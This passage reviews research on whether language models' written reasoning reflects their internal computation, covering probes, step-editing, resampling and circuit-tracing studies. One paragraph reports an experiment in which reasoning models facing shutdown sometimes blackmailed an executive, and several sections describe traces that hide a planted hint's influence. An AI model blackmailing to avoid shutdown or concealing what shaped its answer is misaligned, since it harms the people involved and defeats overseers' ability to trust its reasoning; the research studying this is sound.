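If performative reasoning arises because a question is easy, it should be rarer in weaker models, because the same question is harder for them. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on four smaller models distilled from R1 (trained on its output). The best probe's average accuracy was 55% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for R1, which has 671 billion. In the smallest model, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace.

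Because the questions were the same, this supports the difficulty account better than a comparison of two exams that also differ in subject matter and length of reasoning. But the models differ in more than size. The small models are built on a different base model, Qwen2.5. For the two larger ones, the probes failed at most layers, perhaps because their training was unstable, so some of the difference may come from the probes.

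Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, reached a similar conclusion by altering the model's written reasoning. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. In one example, they replaced a step about mitochondria and cellular respiration with a confident statement that the answer is the Golgi apparatus. The model may ignore the false step, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer, and only in the last case has the altered text clearly determined the outcome.

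The table gives each model's accuracy on unaltered questions, then the share of altered traces in which it followed the error. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5% / 3.9% | 74.8% / 22.3% | 57.9% / 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% / 12.4% | 40.8% / 62.8% | 40.1% / 65.5% |
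| R1 distilled, 7B | 38.5% / 5.1% | 52.4% / 2.7% | 20.2% / 16.8% |

Gemma followed the error more often on tasks that were harder for it. The type of alteration does not appear to explain this. The GSM8K alterations changed numbers and operations while the others changed verbal arguments, but when Jia and Mu used verbal alterations on GSM8K too, Gemma still followed only 6.5% of them. Within MMLU, where the format is constant, the share ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

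The distilled R1 model followed fewer errors on MMLU, where it was more accurate, than on GSM8K. The paper describes this as a break in the pattern, but the model's rates still rise as its accuracy falls. They are just lower than the other models' rates. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning has made such models more likely to check their steps, though for this model they kept only the longer traces, which may have skewed the sample.

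Both experiments suggest that the written steps matter more as a model nears the limit of its ability, but they measure different things. Jia and Mu tested whether the text constrains the answer, and they state that this does not show whether the text reports the model's computation. A model that follows a false statement about the Golgi apparatus may just be responding to confident wording. Jia and Mu also used small models and did not use GPQA.

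Probes applied before the model writes anything provide further support. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), such probes predicted the final answers of five small models almost perfectly on questions about anachronisms and social situations. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped the models most. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they scored 1.000 on anachronisms, 0.998 on social situations and 0.778 on logical deduction, with 0.5 being chance.

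Other results fit the difficulty account less well. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks. It used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which token they favor. At each reasoning step, the researchers checked whether the activations favored the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, and agreement tended to be lower where reasoning improved accuracy more (a correlation of −0.42).

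That result is roughly the opposite of what Boppana and colleagues found, but it depends heavily on one set of planning puzzles, ProsQA, and a rank correlation was not significant. On GPQA-Diamond, agreement averaged 78%. Some of that agreement may not be meaningful, because a step also counts as agreement when the model neither favors the correct answer internally nor writes it in the text, as happens when it cannot work out the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four models scored about 0.9 and the other five between 0.13 and 0.25. This odd split may reflect the measure more than the models.

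Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They forced the model to answer after every sentence of its trace, and they call the sentence that produced the largest jump in confidence the commitment boundary. They discarded traces where the model could already answer correctly without one, which excluded the clearest cases of performative reasoning. Even so, Gemma 4 26B typically crossed the boundary after only 13% to 23% of its tokens, depending on the benchmark. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, crossed it after 43% to 68%. The boundary's position varied more between models than between competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. Difficulty seems to affect whether a model needs the trace at all, while the model's training may have more influence on how long it keeps writing after the boundary.

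### Whether "wait" marks a change of mind

Traces often contain remarks such as "wait" or "let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues call these inflection points and had Gemini label them as reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracking. If such remarks were just a stylistic habit, they should be equally common regardless of the probe's reading.

In 215 of the 522 R1 traces on MMLU, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. These traces had 2.0 inflection points per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. GPT-OSS showed a similar gap, with 5.3 compared with 9.6. The paper's abstract says that inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief, which overstates a roughly twofold difference.

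The remarks also did not reliably coincide with changes in the answer. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probe's leading option between two steps, then looked for inflection points within ten steps of it. In R1's MMLU traces, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in stretches without one, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the remarks sometimes seemed to come before the shift, and the results varied with the window and threshold used. Around these shifts, neither the activations nor the text consistently changed first.

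Scalena and colleagues likewise found that sentences opening with words such as "wait" or "but" were about as common after the commitment boundary as before it, on both GPQA-Diamond and mathematics. The two findings are compatible, because a question that leaves a model uncertain may produce more hesitant wording throughout the trace without any single "wait" marking where the answer changed.

### Stopping the trace early

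If the answer is already available, the rest of the trace may waste computation. Boppana and colleagues tested this by stopping R1 as soon as the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold, then scoring that option against the correct answer. The method requires a well-calibrated probe, so that, for example, options it rates at 95% are correct about 95% of the time. The probe for R1 was roughly calibrated on both exams.

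With a 95% threshold, early exit saved 68% of R1's tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, reports in its summary of *Reasoning Theater* that a 95% threshold saved 33.4% on GPQA-Diamond with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS, Goodfire reports savings of 61.3% on MMLU and 26.1% on GPQA-Diamond. The paper's abstract gives maximum savings of 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, so a savings figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

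R1's performativity rate on GPQA-Diamond is only 0.012, and its text and activations advance together. Yet the savings show that R1 still writes about a third of its tokens after the probe is 95% confident. The rate is an average over the whole trace, so it can be low even when the end of the trace is performative. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a similar probe during training to discourage performative steps.

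### Whether a readable answer is a settled one

All of this assumes that the model has settled on an answer once a probe can read it. The answer may be only a leaning, which later steps test and usually confirm. In R1's trace on the Python question, for example, the probe had reached 90% for an option that the model then abandoned. Written reasoning that ends at the early answer may therefore still have been a real check of it.

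*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines commitment as the point where the model's preference becomes stable, which is a stricter test than whether the answer is readable. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, shows that an answer can be readable well before it is stable. Dalton cut Olmo-3-7B's traces of four- and six-digit additions at successive points and forced an answer at each. The model could often give the right sum before writing anything, but it then did much worse for most of the trace and recovered only near the end. Dalton counted an answer as committed only if it was correct at that point and at every later one. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of the traces met this standard in any condition tested.

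Dalton presents this as a caution about Boppana and colleagues' result, but addition differs from a multiple-choice exam question. A model interrupted while adding the hundreds column may well output a partial result, even if its activations still hold enough information for the full sum. This kind of error is less likely when the answer is a single letter. On MMLU, forced answering also stayed accurate throughout R1's traces, without the dip in the middle seen in addition.

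The 215 highly confident traces come closer to Dalton's standard because the probe's reading stayed at 90% or above throughout. They make up 41% of R1's MMLU traces, compared with 24% for GPT-OSS. Such traces are the best candidates for performative reasoning in the strict sense. In the remaining traces, an early reading could indicate anything from near-certainty to a weak guess.

Scalena and colleagues forced GPT-OSS-20B to answer hard science questions from GPQA-Diamond before it had finished reasoning. In 409 of 626 traces (65%), it gave at least one fairly confident answer that differed from its final one. The sample overrepresents such cases because it includes only traces in which reasoning made a substantial difference. Still, a single early answer to a hard question can be a poor guide to the final one, even when the model's confidence looks high.

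The text after an answer stabilizes can still be useful. As Goodfire notes, checking an answer that is 95% likely to be right is sensible if accuracy matters more than saving compute. Forced answering also makes the model choose when it might otherwise have kept comparing the options. Scalena and colleagues add that later steps could affect things their method does not measure, such as the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions.

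The multiple-choice format further limits the conclusions. The correct answer is already in the prompt, and a model can lean toward it because two options look absurd or one is phrased like a textbook. Suppose the carbon-14 exercise offered four ages. Decoding "C" early with a probe would show that the model favored 17,190 years, but not whether it had counted three half-lives, remembered the exercise or ruled out the other options. The model could still be developing the explanation in the text after settling on the letter. Early commitment also occurs without answer options, as in the open-answer mathematics problems used by Scalena and colleagues.

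### Why hints go unmentioned where reasoning looks genuine

In Anthropic's experiment, models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, whereas Boppana and colleagues found that R1's reasoning was more genuine on the harder exam. These results need not conflict, because they concern different aspects of faithfulness. A hint test detects whether the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer, while the performativity rate compares when the answer becomes available inside the model with when it becomes available in the text.

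Suppose a GPQA question asks which of four products a reaction yields, and the prompt adds that a professor favors C. The model initially has no strong preference among the answers. The hint tilts it slightly toward C, so it looks for mechanisms that would produce C, finds one that seems to work and becomes more confident as it writes. The probe and monitor readings for C rise together, and the performativity rate is close to zero. But the trace never mentions the professor, and without the remark the model would have explored a different mechanism. Zaman and Srivastava found that an unmentioned hint can influence the answer through the written steps, as in this example.

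The reverse can happen on an easy question. The model can have the answer as soon as it reads the prompt, write that the professor's suggestion settles the matter, and still spend a page reviewing all four options. Most of that trace is performative, even though the model admitted using the hint.

Difficulty may push the two measures in opposite directions. On a hard question, a model has less knowledge to weigh against an outside suggestion, and it also needs the trace more to reach any answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes reasoning bent toward a planted answer from an answer fixed before the reasoning begins, with no hint involved. Boppana and colleagues planted no hints, so their near-zero rate for R1 on GPQA-Diamond cannot show that its traces there include everything that influenced the answer.

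## Which written steps the answer depends on in mathematics and puzzles

We can find out when a model settles on an answer without learning which sentences in the trace led to it. A trace for a competition problem can run to 150 sentences, and some may determine the approach while others only restate it.

### Measuring the effect of one step

Let q be the question, r the trace and a the answer the model gave. The experimenter alters step i, which turns r into r′, and compares the probability of the same answer in both cases:

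effect of step i = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

Suppose the carbon-14 trace states that three half-lives have passed, and the model then answers 17,190 years with probability 0.90. When the experimenter changes "three" to "two", the probability of that answer falls to 0.30. With natural logarithms, the effect is −0.105 − (−1.204) = 1.10, so the original wording made the answer three times as probable. If the model had memorized the exercise, the probability might fall only to 0.88, an effect of 0.02.

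Logarithms magnify changes between small probabilities. A drop in an answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.005 gives an effect of 1.39, although the model would hardly ever give that answer in either case. Some researchers therefore use the plain difference in probability.

The result also depends on what happens to the text after the altered step. If a later line still reads "3 × 5,730 = 17,190", the model can copy the answer from there, and the earlier step looks useless. If the experimenter cuts the trace right after the step and makes the model answer immediately, a step that only helps with later reasoning also looks useless. Having the model rewrite the rest of the trace after the altered step avoids both problems but takes far more computation.

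Experimenters must also choose how to alter the step. Deleting it, which researchers have also tried on medical questions, can leave a "therefore" with nothing before it. Corrupting it, for example by changing a digit (or, in chemistry, a drafted molecule), inserts a mistake that the model would probably not have made and may well detect. In resampling, the experimenter cuts the trace just before the step and lets the model write a new sentence and everything after it. The new sentence is drawn from the model's own probabilities given the preceding text, so the result is a trace the model could easily have written anyway. However, the experimenter has less control over the change, because the new sentence often repeats the old one in different words.

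### Plans and doubts

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled traces sentence by sentence in *Thought Anchors*. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect trace, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, the model finished the solution 100 times with the sentence kept and 100 times from just before it, writing a new sentence in its place. They then discarded replacements that meant nearly the same as the original.

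Each set of runs gives a distribution of final answers, and the importance of a sentence is the difference between the two distributions. If p is the distribution with the sentence and p′ the distribution with a different sentence in its place, then

importance = Σₐ p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)]

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the sentence makes no difference. Suppose that 80% of runs with the sentence end in "19" and 20% in "20", and that the shares are 40% and 60% without it. The sentence's importance is then 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

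A language model labelled each sentence by its function. Calculations made up 32.7% of sentences, recalled facts 20.1%, plans 15.5%, and expressions of uncertainty, which include backtracking, 14.0%. Calculations appeared to matter most when Bogdan and colleagues forced an answer after each sentence, but plans and expressions of uncertainty appeared to matter most under resampling. This is because once a model has written that it will convert a number to decimal, it does the conversion in nearly every run, so the plan largely determines the outcome even though the arithmetic may be indispensable.

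One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. But the leading 6 needs only three bits (110), so the correct answer is 19. The share of runs that ended correctly declined over sentences 6 to 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal. It went on to compute 419,430, found that this takes 19 bits, rechecked its work because of the conflict with 20, and concluded that leading zeros do not count. Forced answering did not detect the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model had decided to do the conversion but could not yet give its result.

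Sentences can also influence the rest of the trace without improving the answer. In another problem, the model had to compare how many 4s and 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. It wrote that the difference it had found seemed large, and this remark raised by 32 percentage points the chance that the model would later propose going through each step again. The model rechecked its work but still gave a wrong answer. It had counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49.

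Bogdan and colleagues also looked for these sentences using the model's attention heads, the components of a transformer that fetch information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrate their weight on a few sentences. Largely the same heads did this on different problems, and the sentences that received the most weight were mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks.

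Attention and influence are only weakly linked. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads tended to affect later sentences more, but the correlation was only 0.22. Self-checks drew a lot of attention but had little effect on the final answer. Switching off 512 receiver heads, over a quarter of the model's total, cut accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off the same number of mostly other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%. With 256 heads switched off, the results were closer, at 49% and 53%. Receiver heads probably matter more than other heads, but the reasoning does not pass through them alone.

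The ranking of sentence types also held in a second distilled model, Llama 8B. But both studies used the same ten problems, which were selected to favor uncertain outcomes. If a model solves a problem every time, no sentence can score highly, because replacing it with anything else the model would naturally write leaves the answer unchanged.

### Ideas that come back after removal

When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model may write the same idea a few lines later, and the sentence then seems unimportant. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled each time the idea returned, until it no longer appeared. The number of rounds this takes is the idea's resilience. They then measured the idea's effect using only traces in which it never reappeared.

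The main test used a blackmail scenario rather than a mathematical problem. Four reasoning models learned from invented office emails that they were about to be shut down, and sometimes blackmailed the executive responsible. All types of sentence looked about equally important under the original measure, but plans stood out under the new one, while statements about the model's own survival had almost no effect and disappeared after one to four rounds. The same correction applies to a mathematical trace, where a model can easily restate a formula that an experimenter has removed.

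Macar and colleagues also compared artificial insertions, written by hand, with natural ones, resampled from what the model itself might have written at that point. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if the insertion were absent after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones. Handwritten sentences barely changed the final decision on average, whereas some types of resampled sentence eliminated blackmail. Part of this gap could arise because resampled sentences may also fit the situation more closely. Even so, the comparison suggests that experiments with artificial insertions, including the mistakes that Lanham and colleagues planted in 2023, may underestimate how much models rely on their traces.

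Macar and colleagues also tested planted hints. They chose 40 exam questions on which a professor's supposed opinion drew the distilled 14-billion-parameter R1 model toward a wrong option, and for each question they chose one trace that never mentioned the professor. They copied the opening sentences of that trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the professor's option, and the increase was usually gradual. The answer therefore depended on the written steps even though the trace was unfaithful. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", and the finding is consistent with Zaman and Srivastava's result on unmentioned hints.

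### Steps with almost no effect

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, looked for steps that appear useful but don't affect the answer. They call these decorative steps, and they call the steps that do affect the answer true-thinking steps. To test a step, they changed its numbers by up to 3 in either direction, or deleted the step if it had no numbers. They then forced the model to answer immediately and recorded how much the probability of its original answer changed.

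They measured each step in two settings. In one, the earlier steps were intact, and in the other, the numbers in those steps were wrong as well. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) averages the sizes of the two effects:

TTS = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|)

Suppose one line correctly checks an earlier result. If the earlier steps are intact, spoiling the check might lower the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.93, because the model can reach the answer without it. If the earlier steps are already spoiled, spoiling the check too might lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26. A test that used only the intact trace would show just the 0.02 drop, making the check look unimportant.

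Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of steps were decorative by this standard in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. High scores were rare. In a distilled 7-billion-parameter R1 model on a harder competition, 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and only 2.3% above 0.7. Most low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one trace, the model found the side of an octagon to be 4.14 inches, wrote "wait", computed it again to more decimal places and got 4.14. Every sentence of the second computation scored below 0.005.

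These shares probably overstate how much of a trace doesn't affect the answer. The score relies on forced answering, which Bogdan and colleagues found misses the importance of plans. If Zhao and colleagues had scored sentence 13 of the base-16 problem, the model would have been unable to give the right answer with or without the sentence, so a turning point could have been classed as decorative.

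Their pruning test partly answers this. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps and gave the model the shortened trace, the model kept most of its accuracy. Deleting high-scoring steps quickly ruined its accuracy. But the shortened trace still contains results that the model reached by following its plans, so the test cannot show that the model would have reached them without the plans.

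Pruned traces make useful training material. After training on 300 of them, Nemotron3-Nano-30B wrote shorter traces and kept its accuracy of 88% on competition mathematics. The paper reports a 66% reduction in length, but its own figures show a reduction of a third, from 732 tokens to 488.

Zhao and colleagues could also change whether a model used a step. They averaged the activations of very high-scoring steps, subtracted the average for steps that scored zero, and added the difference to the activations of a false step that the model had been ignoring. At the most responsive layer, this turned a correct answer into a wrong one 49.8% of the time for the distilled Qwen 7B model, compared with 2.0% for a random change of the same size. For the distilled Llama 8B model, the figures were 14.0% and 5.0%. The score therefore corresponds to something in the activations, though how strongly depends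 on the model.

### Self-checks in the Tower of Hanoi

A study of a puzzle found that self-checks were important, although the evidence so far makes them look rather unimportant. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) tested two open models, gpt-oss 20b and 120b, on a task adapted from this puzzle. Both models solved the task about 95% of the time when set to reason at length.

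Their traces showed six main patterns of reasoning, including systematic search, analogies, and strategic problem solving of a kind that people also use. Within the strategic passages, the researchers edited the lines where the model verified its own work, correcting mistaken verifications and corrupting correct ones. Both kinds of edit affected the accuracy of the final solution, so the content of these checks helped determine the answer.

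The contrast with the octagon probably comes from what the model does after a check. When it computes 4.14 a second time, it has already written the answer, so the second computation matters only if the result is different. In a puzzle that takes many moves, a model that wrongly approves one move will plan the next from a position that doesn't exist. Bogdan and colleagues found that self-checks tended to come in the second half of a trace, when a mathematical solution may already be complete.

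Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small subnetworks (the experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. The study traced verification to a small set of these experts. Combining their outputs was enough to make the model start verifying.

### Patching from the trace to the answer

Editing a written step can show that the answer depends on it, but not how the step's content reaches the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied how this happens in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. These models write a reasoning trace and then a separate answer, which is often a tidy worked solution.

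As the model wrote its answer, certain attention heads in the middle layers attended first to the beginning of the trace and then to progressively later parts. In the 8-billion-parameter model, these heads were in layers 8 to 16. Their attention often stopped advancing at a "wait" or "alternatively", where the trace had finished one solution and begun to check it or try another.

Attention to a written step does not prove that the answer depends on it, so Zhang and colleagues made small changes to a trace in a controlled task and patched the activations of its key tokens. This could flip the final answer, and the effect suggests that information passes from the trace to the answer in the middle layers.

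The result shows that the trace affects the answer, but not that the model needed the trace. When Zhang and colleagues made the models skip it, accuracy on competition mathematics dropped by about 10% for the distilled models and 5% for the full R1. This comparison is imperfect because the prompt still told the models to reason step by step, and they could do so in the answer itself.

The information also seems to be spread over many components. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) prompted Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small ordinary model, to write out its steps on simple word problems. They then copied the output of attention heads from these runs into runs without written steps. Copying one head at a time made no meaningful difference, but copying a selected group together moved the model's output toward what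 it produced with written steps.

### Models that repair a damaged step

If a model gives the same answer after an experimenter has introduced an error into a step, it may never have used the step, or it may have detected the error and worked around it. For example, after reading "two half-lives have passed", a model can write "wait, one eighth is three halvings" and still arrive at 17,190 years.

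von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how often models recover in this way. They altered the traces of nine open reasoning models at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and had each model continue eight times from every altered trace. The problems comprised 600 in mathematics, 231 in science and 326 in logic. Some alterations were harmless in content, such as a paraphrase of the trace so far or one step written by another model. Others replaced a step with a Wikipedia paragraph or the opening of an unrelated trace, filled it with random characters, or added a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact.

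The models nearly always recovered, meaning that at least five of the eight continuations ended correctly. Larger models recovered more reliably, and early damage did more harm than late damage. Recovery often began with an expression of doubt such as "let me check". Recovering from irrelevant or misleading insertions lengthened some traces by more than 200%. Paraphrasing, by contrast, shortened the traces and lowered accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues connect this to the models expressing doubt less often after their traces were paraphrased.

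The recovery rate is high partly because the sample included only problems that all nine models had already solved. It can't be used to predict recovery on problems at the edge of a model's ability, where Jia and Mu found that models followed planted errors more often.

The text a model writes after an error is inserted into its reasoning shows more than its final answer does. In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, a Brown University study, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps. They put a wrong number into the trace, let the model continue, and sorted the continuations into four groups.

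| What the model did after the error | By hand (60 traces) | By a judge model (3,072 traces) |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added an odd step that led back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Wrote the right answer despite its own wrong sums | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The final answer was correct in about 97% of the traces sorted by hand. A test based only on the answer would have counted the damaged steps as idle in all of these traces, including the 73% in which the model explicitly responded to the damage. The two smaller groups with correct answers are better evidence of post-hoc rationalization. In one trace, after the experimenters changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500, the model subtracted 325 to get back to the right total, which makes sense only if it already had some information about the total.

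A correction that the model writes out is harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues point out that the model might have detected that the sum was wrong, or that the line did not fit an answer it had already computed. The text would look the same in both cases.

### Scoring only the correct traces

Researchers often restrict a test to problems that the model answered correctly, so that they do not confuse unfaithful reasoning with plain error. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, show that this changes the result. Let C be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly and 0 otherwise. Let A be 1 if its answer changes as it should after an edit to the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The score on correct traces then exceeds the score on all traces by

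gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 problems. After an edit, its answer changes appropriately on 60 of those 80, but on only 5 of the 20 it got wrong. The score is 75% on the correct traces and 65% on all of them. The covariance between solving a problem and changing the answer appropriately is 0.60 − 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.08. Dividing this by 0.80, the share of problems solved, gives the gap of 10 percentage points between the two scores.

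Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems for which a program could compute the right answer after any edit. On 1,000 problems, scoring only GLM-5.3's correct traces raised its apparent faithfulness by 7.4 points. The gap was positive in all four model deployments they tested. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3, and the rest is unexplained. The number of operations presumably matters because longer problems make both a correct answer and an appropriate change less likely.

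A gap of this size would not overturn most findings in this field, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. The gap could also be smaller where models use shortcuts. A model that gets the right answer from a memorized exercise counts as correct but does not respond to the edit, which lowers the score on correct traces. Pan and Pan detected no use of shortcuts in these arithmetic runs.

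They propose scoring every trace, right or wrong, whenever the correct answer after the edit is known. This is usually possible in mathematics but often impossible on open-ended questions, and they ask researchers at least to state which traces a score covers. Practice varies even within single papers. They report that Arcuschin and colleagues used only correct solutions in the Putnam test but not in the test with reversed comparisons. They also report that Bogdan and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect traces in mathematics but kept only correct ones in an analysis of MMLU.

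### When the edit changes the mechanism

The addition experiments raise a more basic difficulty: a model may rely on a step until someone tampers with it. For 111 + 435, the trace that Kang and colleagues used reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model continued with 641. Over 256 additions, the model continued with the altered sum at this step only 21.1% of the time, and the average across the five steps they tested was 39.3%.

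Apparently, the model normally draws on the previous sum but shifts its attention elsewhere when that sum looks wrong. To test whether the model mostly ignores what it has written, Kang and colleagues recorded its attention patterns on ordinary, unedited additions and forced it to use them while it processed the edited text. It then continued with the altered sum 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from edited additions, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so freezing attention does not by itself explain the increase.

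Patching at different layers supports this account. When Kang and colleagues inserted the false number's activations at a layer between 5 and 19, the model mostly continued with the altered sum. Insertions at earlier layers mostly failed, perhaps because the model could still detect the inconsistency and adjust. Insertions at later layers also failed, presumably because the model had already computed the result.

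The number 511 appears twice in the trace, so changing only one copy creates a contradiction. When Kang and colleagues changed both copies, the model continued with the altered sum in every case. When they changed only the last statement of the total, the model always gave the original final answer, but when they changed the last two, it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time.

Forcing attention patterns on a model could itself create a reliance that does not normally exist. This objection applies less to the consistent edits, though they also introduce false arithmetic earlier in the written steps. Kang and colleagues conclude that written steps and an internal estimate of the answer are usually active together, and that an edit changes the balance between them. Three-digit addition is well suited to showing this because the model can do it without writing anything. They suspect the same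 thing happens on harder problems, since each step of a long derivation is still easy.

They call for methods that measure or limit the side effects of an intervention instead of assuming there are none. Resampling already limits them somewhat, because it does not insert a contradiction for the model to detect. But it cannot replace 511 with 611 on demand, so it cannot test whether the model later uses a particular number in the trace.

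## Tracing the circuits behind written mathematics

Editing a written step can change the mechanism that an experimenter wants to observe. In circuit tracing, researchers instead leave the text as it is, choose one token that the model wrote, and map the internal features that led to it. They intervene only afterwards, to check the map.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from October 2024. Haiku is not a reasoning model, but it writes out steps when asked. In a few cases, the researchers could compare a written calculation with the internal computation that produced it.

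### How to build an attribution graph

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which fetch information from earlier tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes the information at each token. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

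Two related tools break this activity into pieces that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment, and rebuilds the activations from that list. A transcoder, which Singhal and Kumar used on their hint-trained Gemma, predicts an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can therefore substitute it for the MLP and follow a computation from feature to feature. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda developed this use of transcoders for tracing circuits.

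Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ, a_ℓ for the features there and ŷ_ℓ for the predicted MLP output, then

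a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D to make ŷ_ℓ match the real MLP output, with a penalty for using many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 235 active features per token on average and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations, the researchers add an error node that supplies the difference. They also fix the attention patterns to those from the original run. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

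With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum. A source feature s contributes its activation times a weight, a_s × w, to a target feature, and this product is the strength of the arrow between them in the attribution graph. Suppose a feature for numbers ending in 6 contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 to a target, and a feature for numbers ending in 9 contributes 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. If the target switches on above 1.5, it does so only when both features contribute.

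Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning step keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the chosen token. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by 20%. The researchers then group features with related meanings by hand.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the last stage is to test its predictions in Haiku itself. In the graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favor "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku had apparently identified the state as an intermediate step,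 without writing it down.

The researchers chose their labels and groups before running these tests. They put most weight on changes in Haiku's output, because the way the intervention works guarantees some of the agreement between features.

### How Haiku adds, and how it explains adding

For 36 + 59, the graph contains parallel routes. One estimates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. Another handles only the last digit, where features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to "the sum ends in 5". Haiku answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

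Between the input digits and the sum are what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one that is active when a number ending in 6 meets a number ending in 9. The model needs this intermediate stage because of how features add up their inputs. Let h(a, b) be the total input to a feature on the problem a + b. Since each number contributes separately,

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

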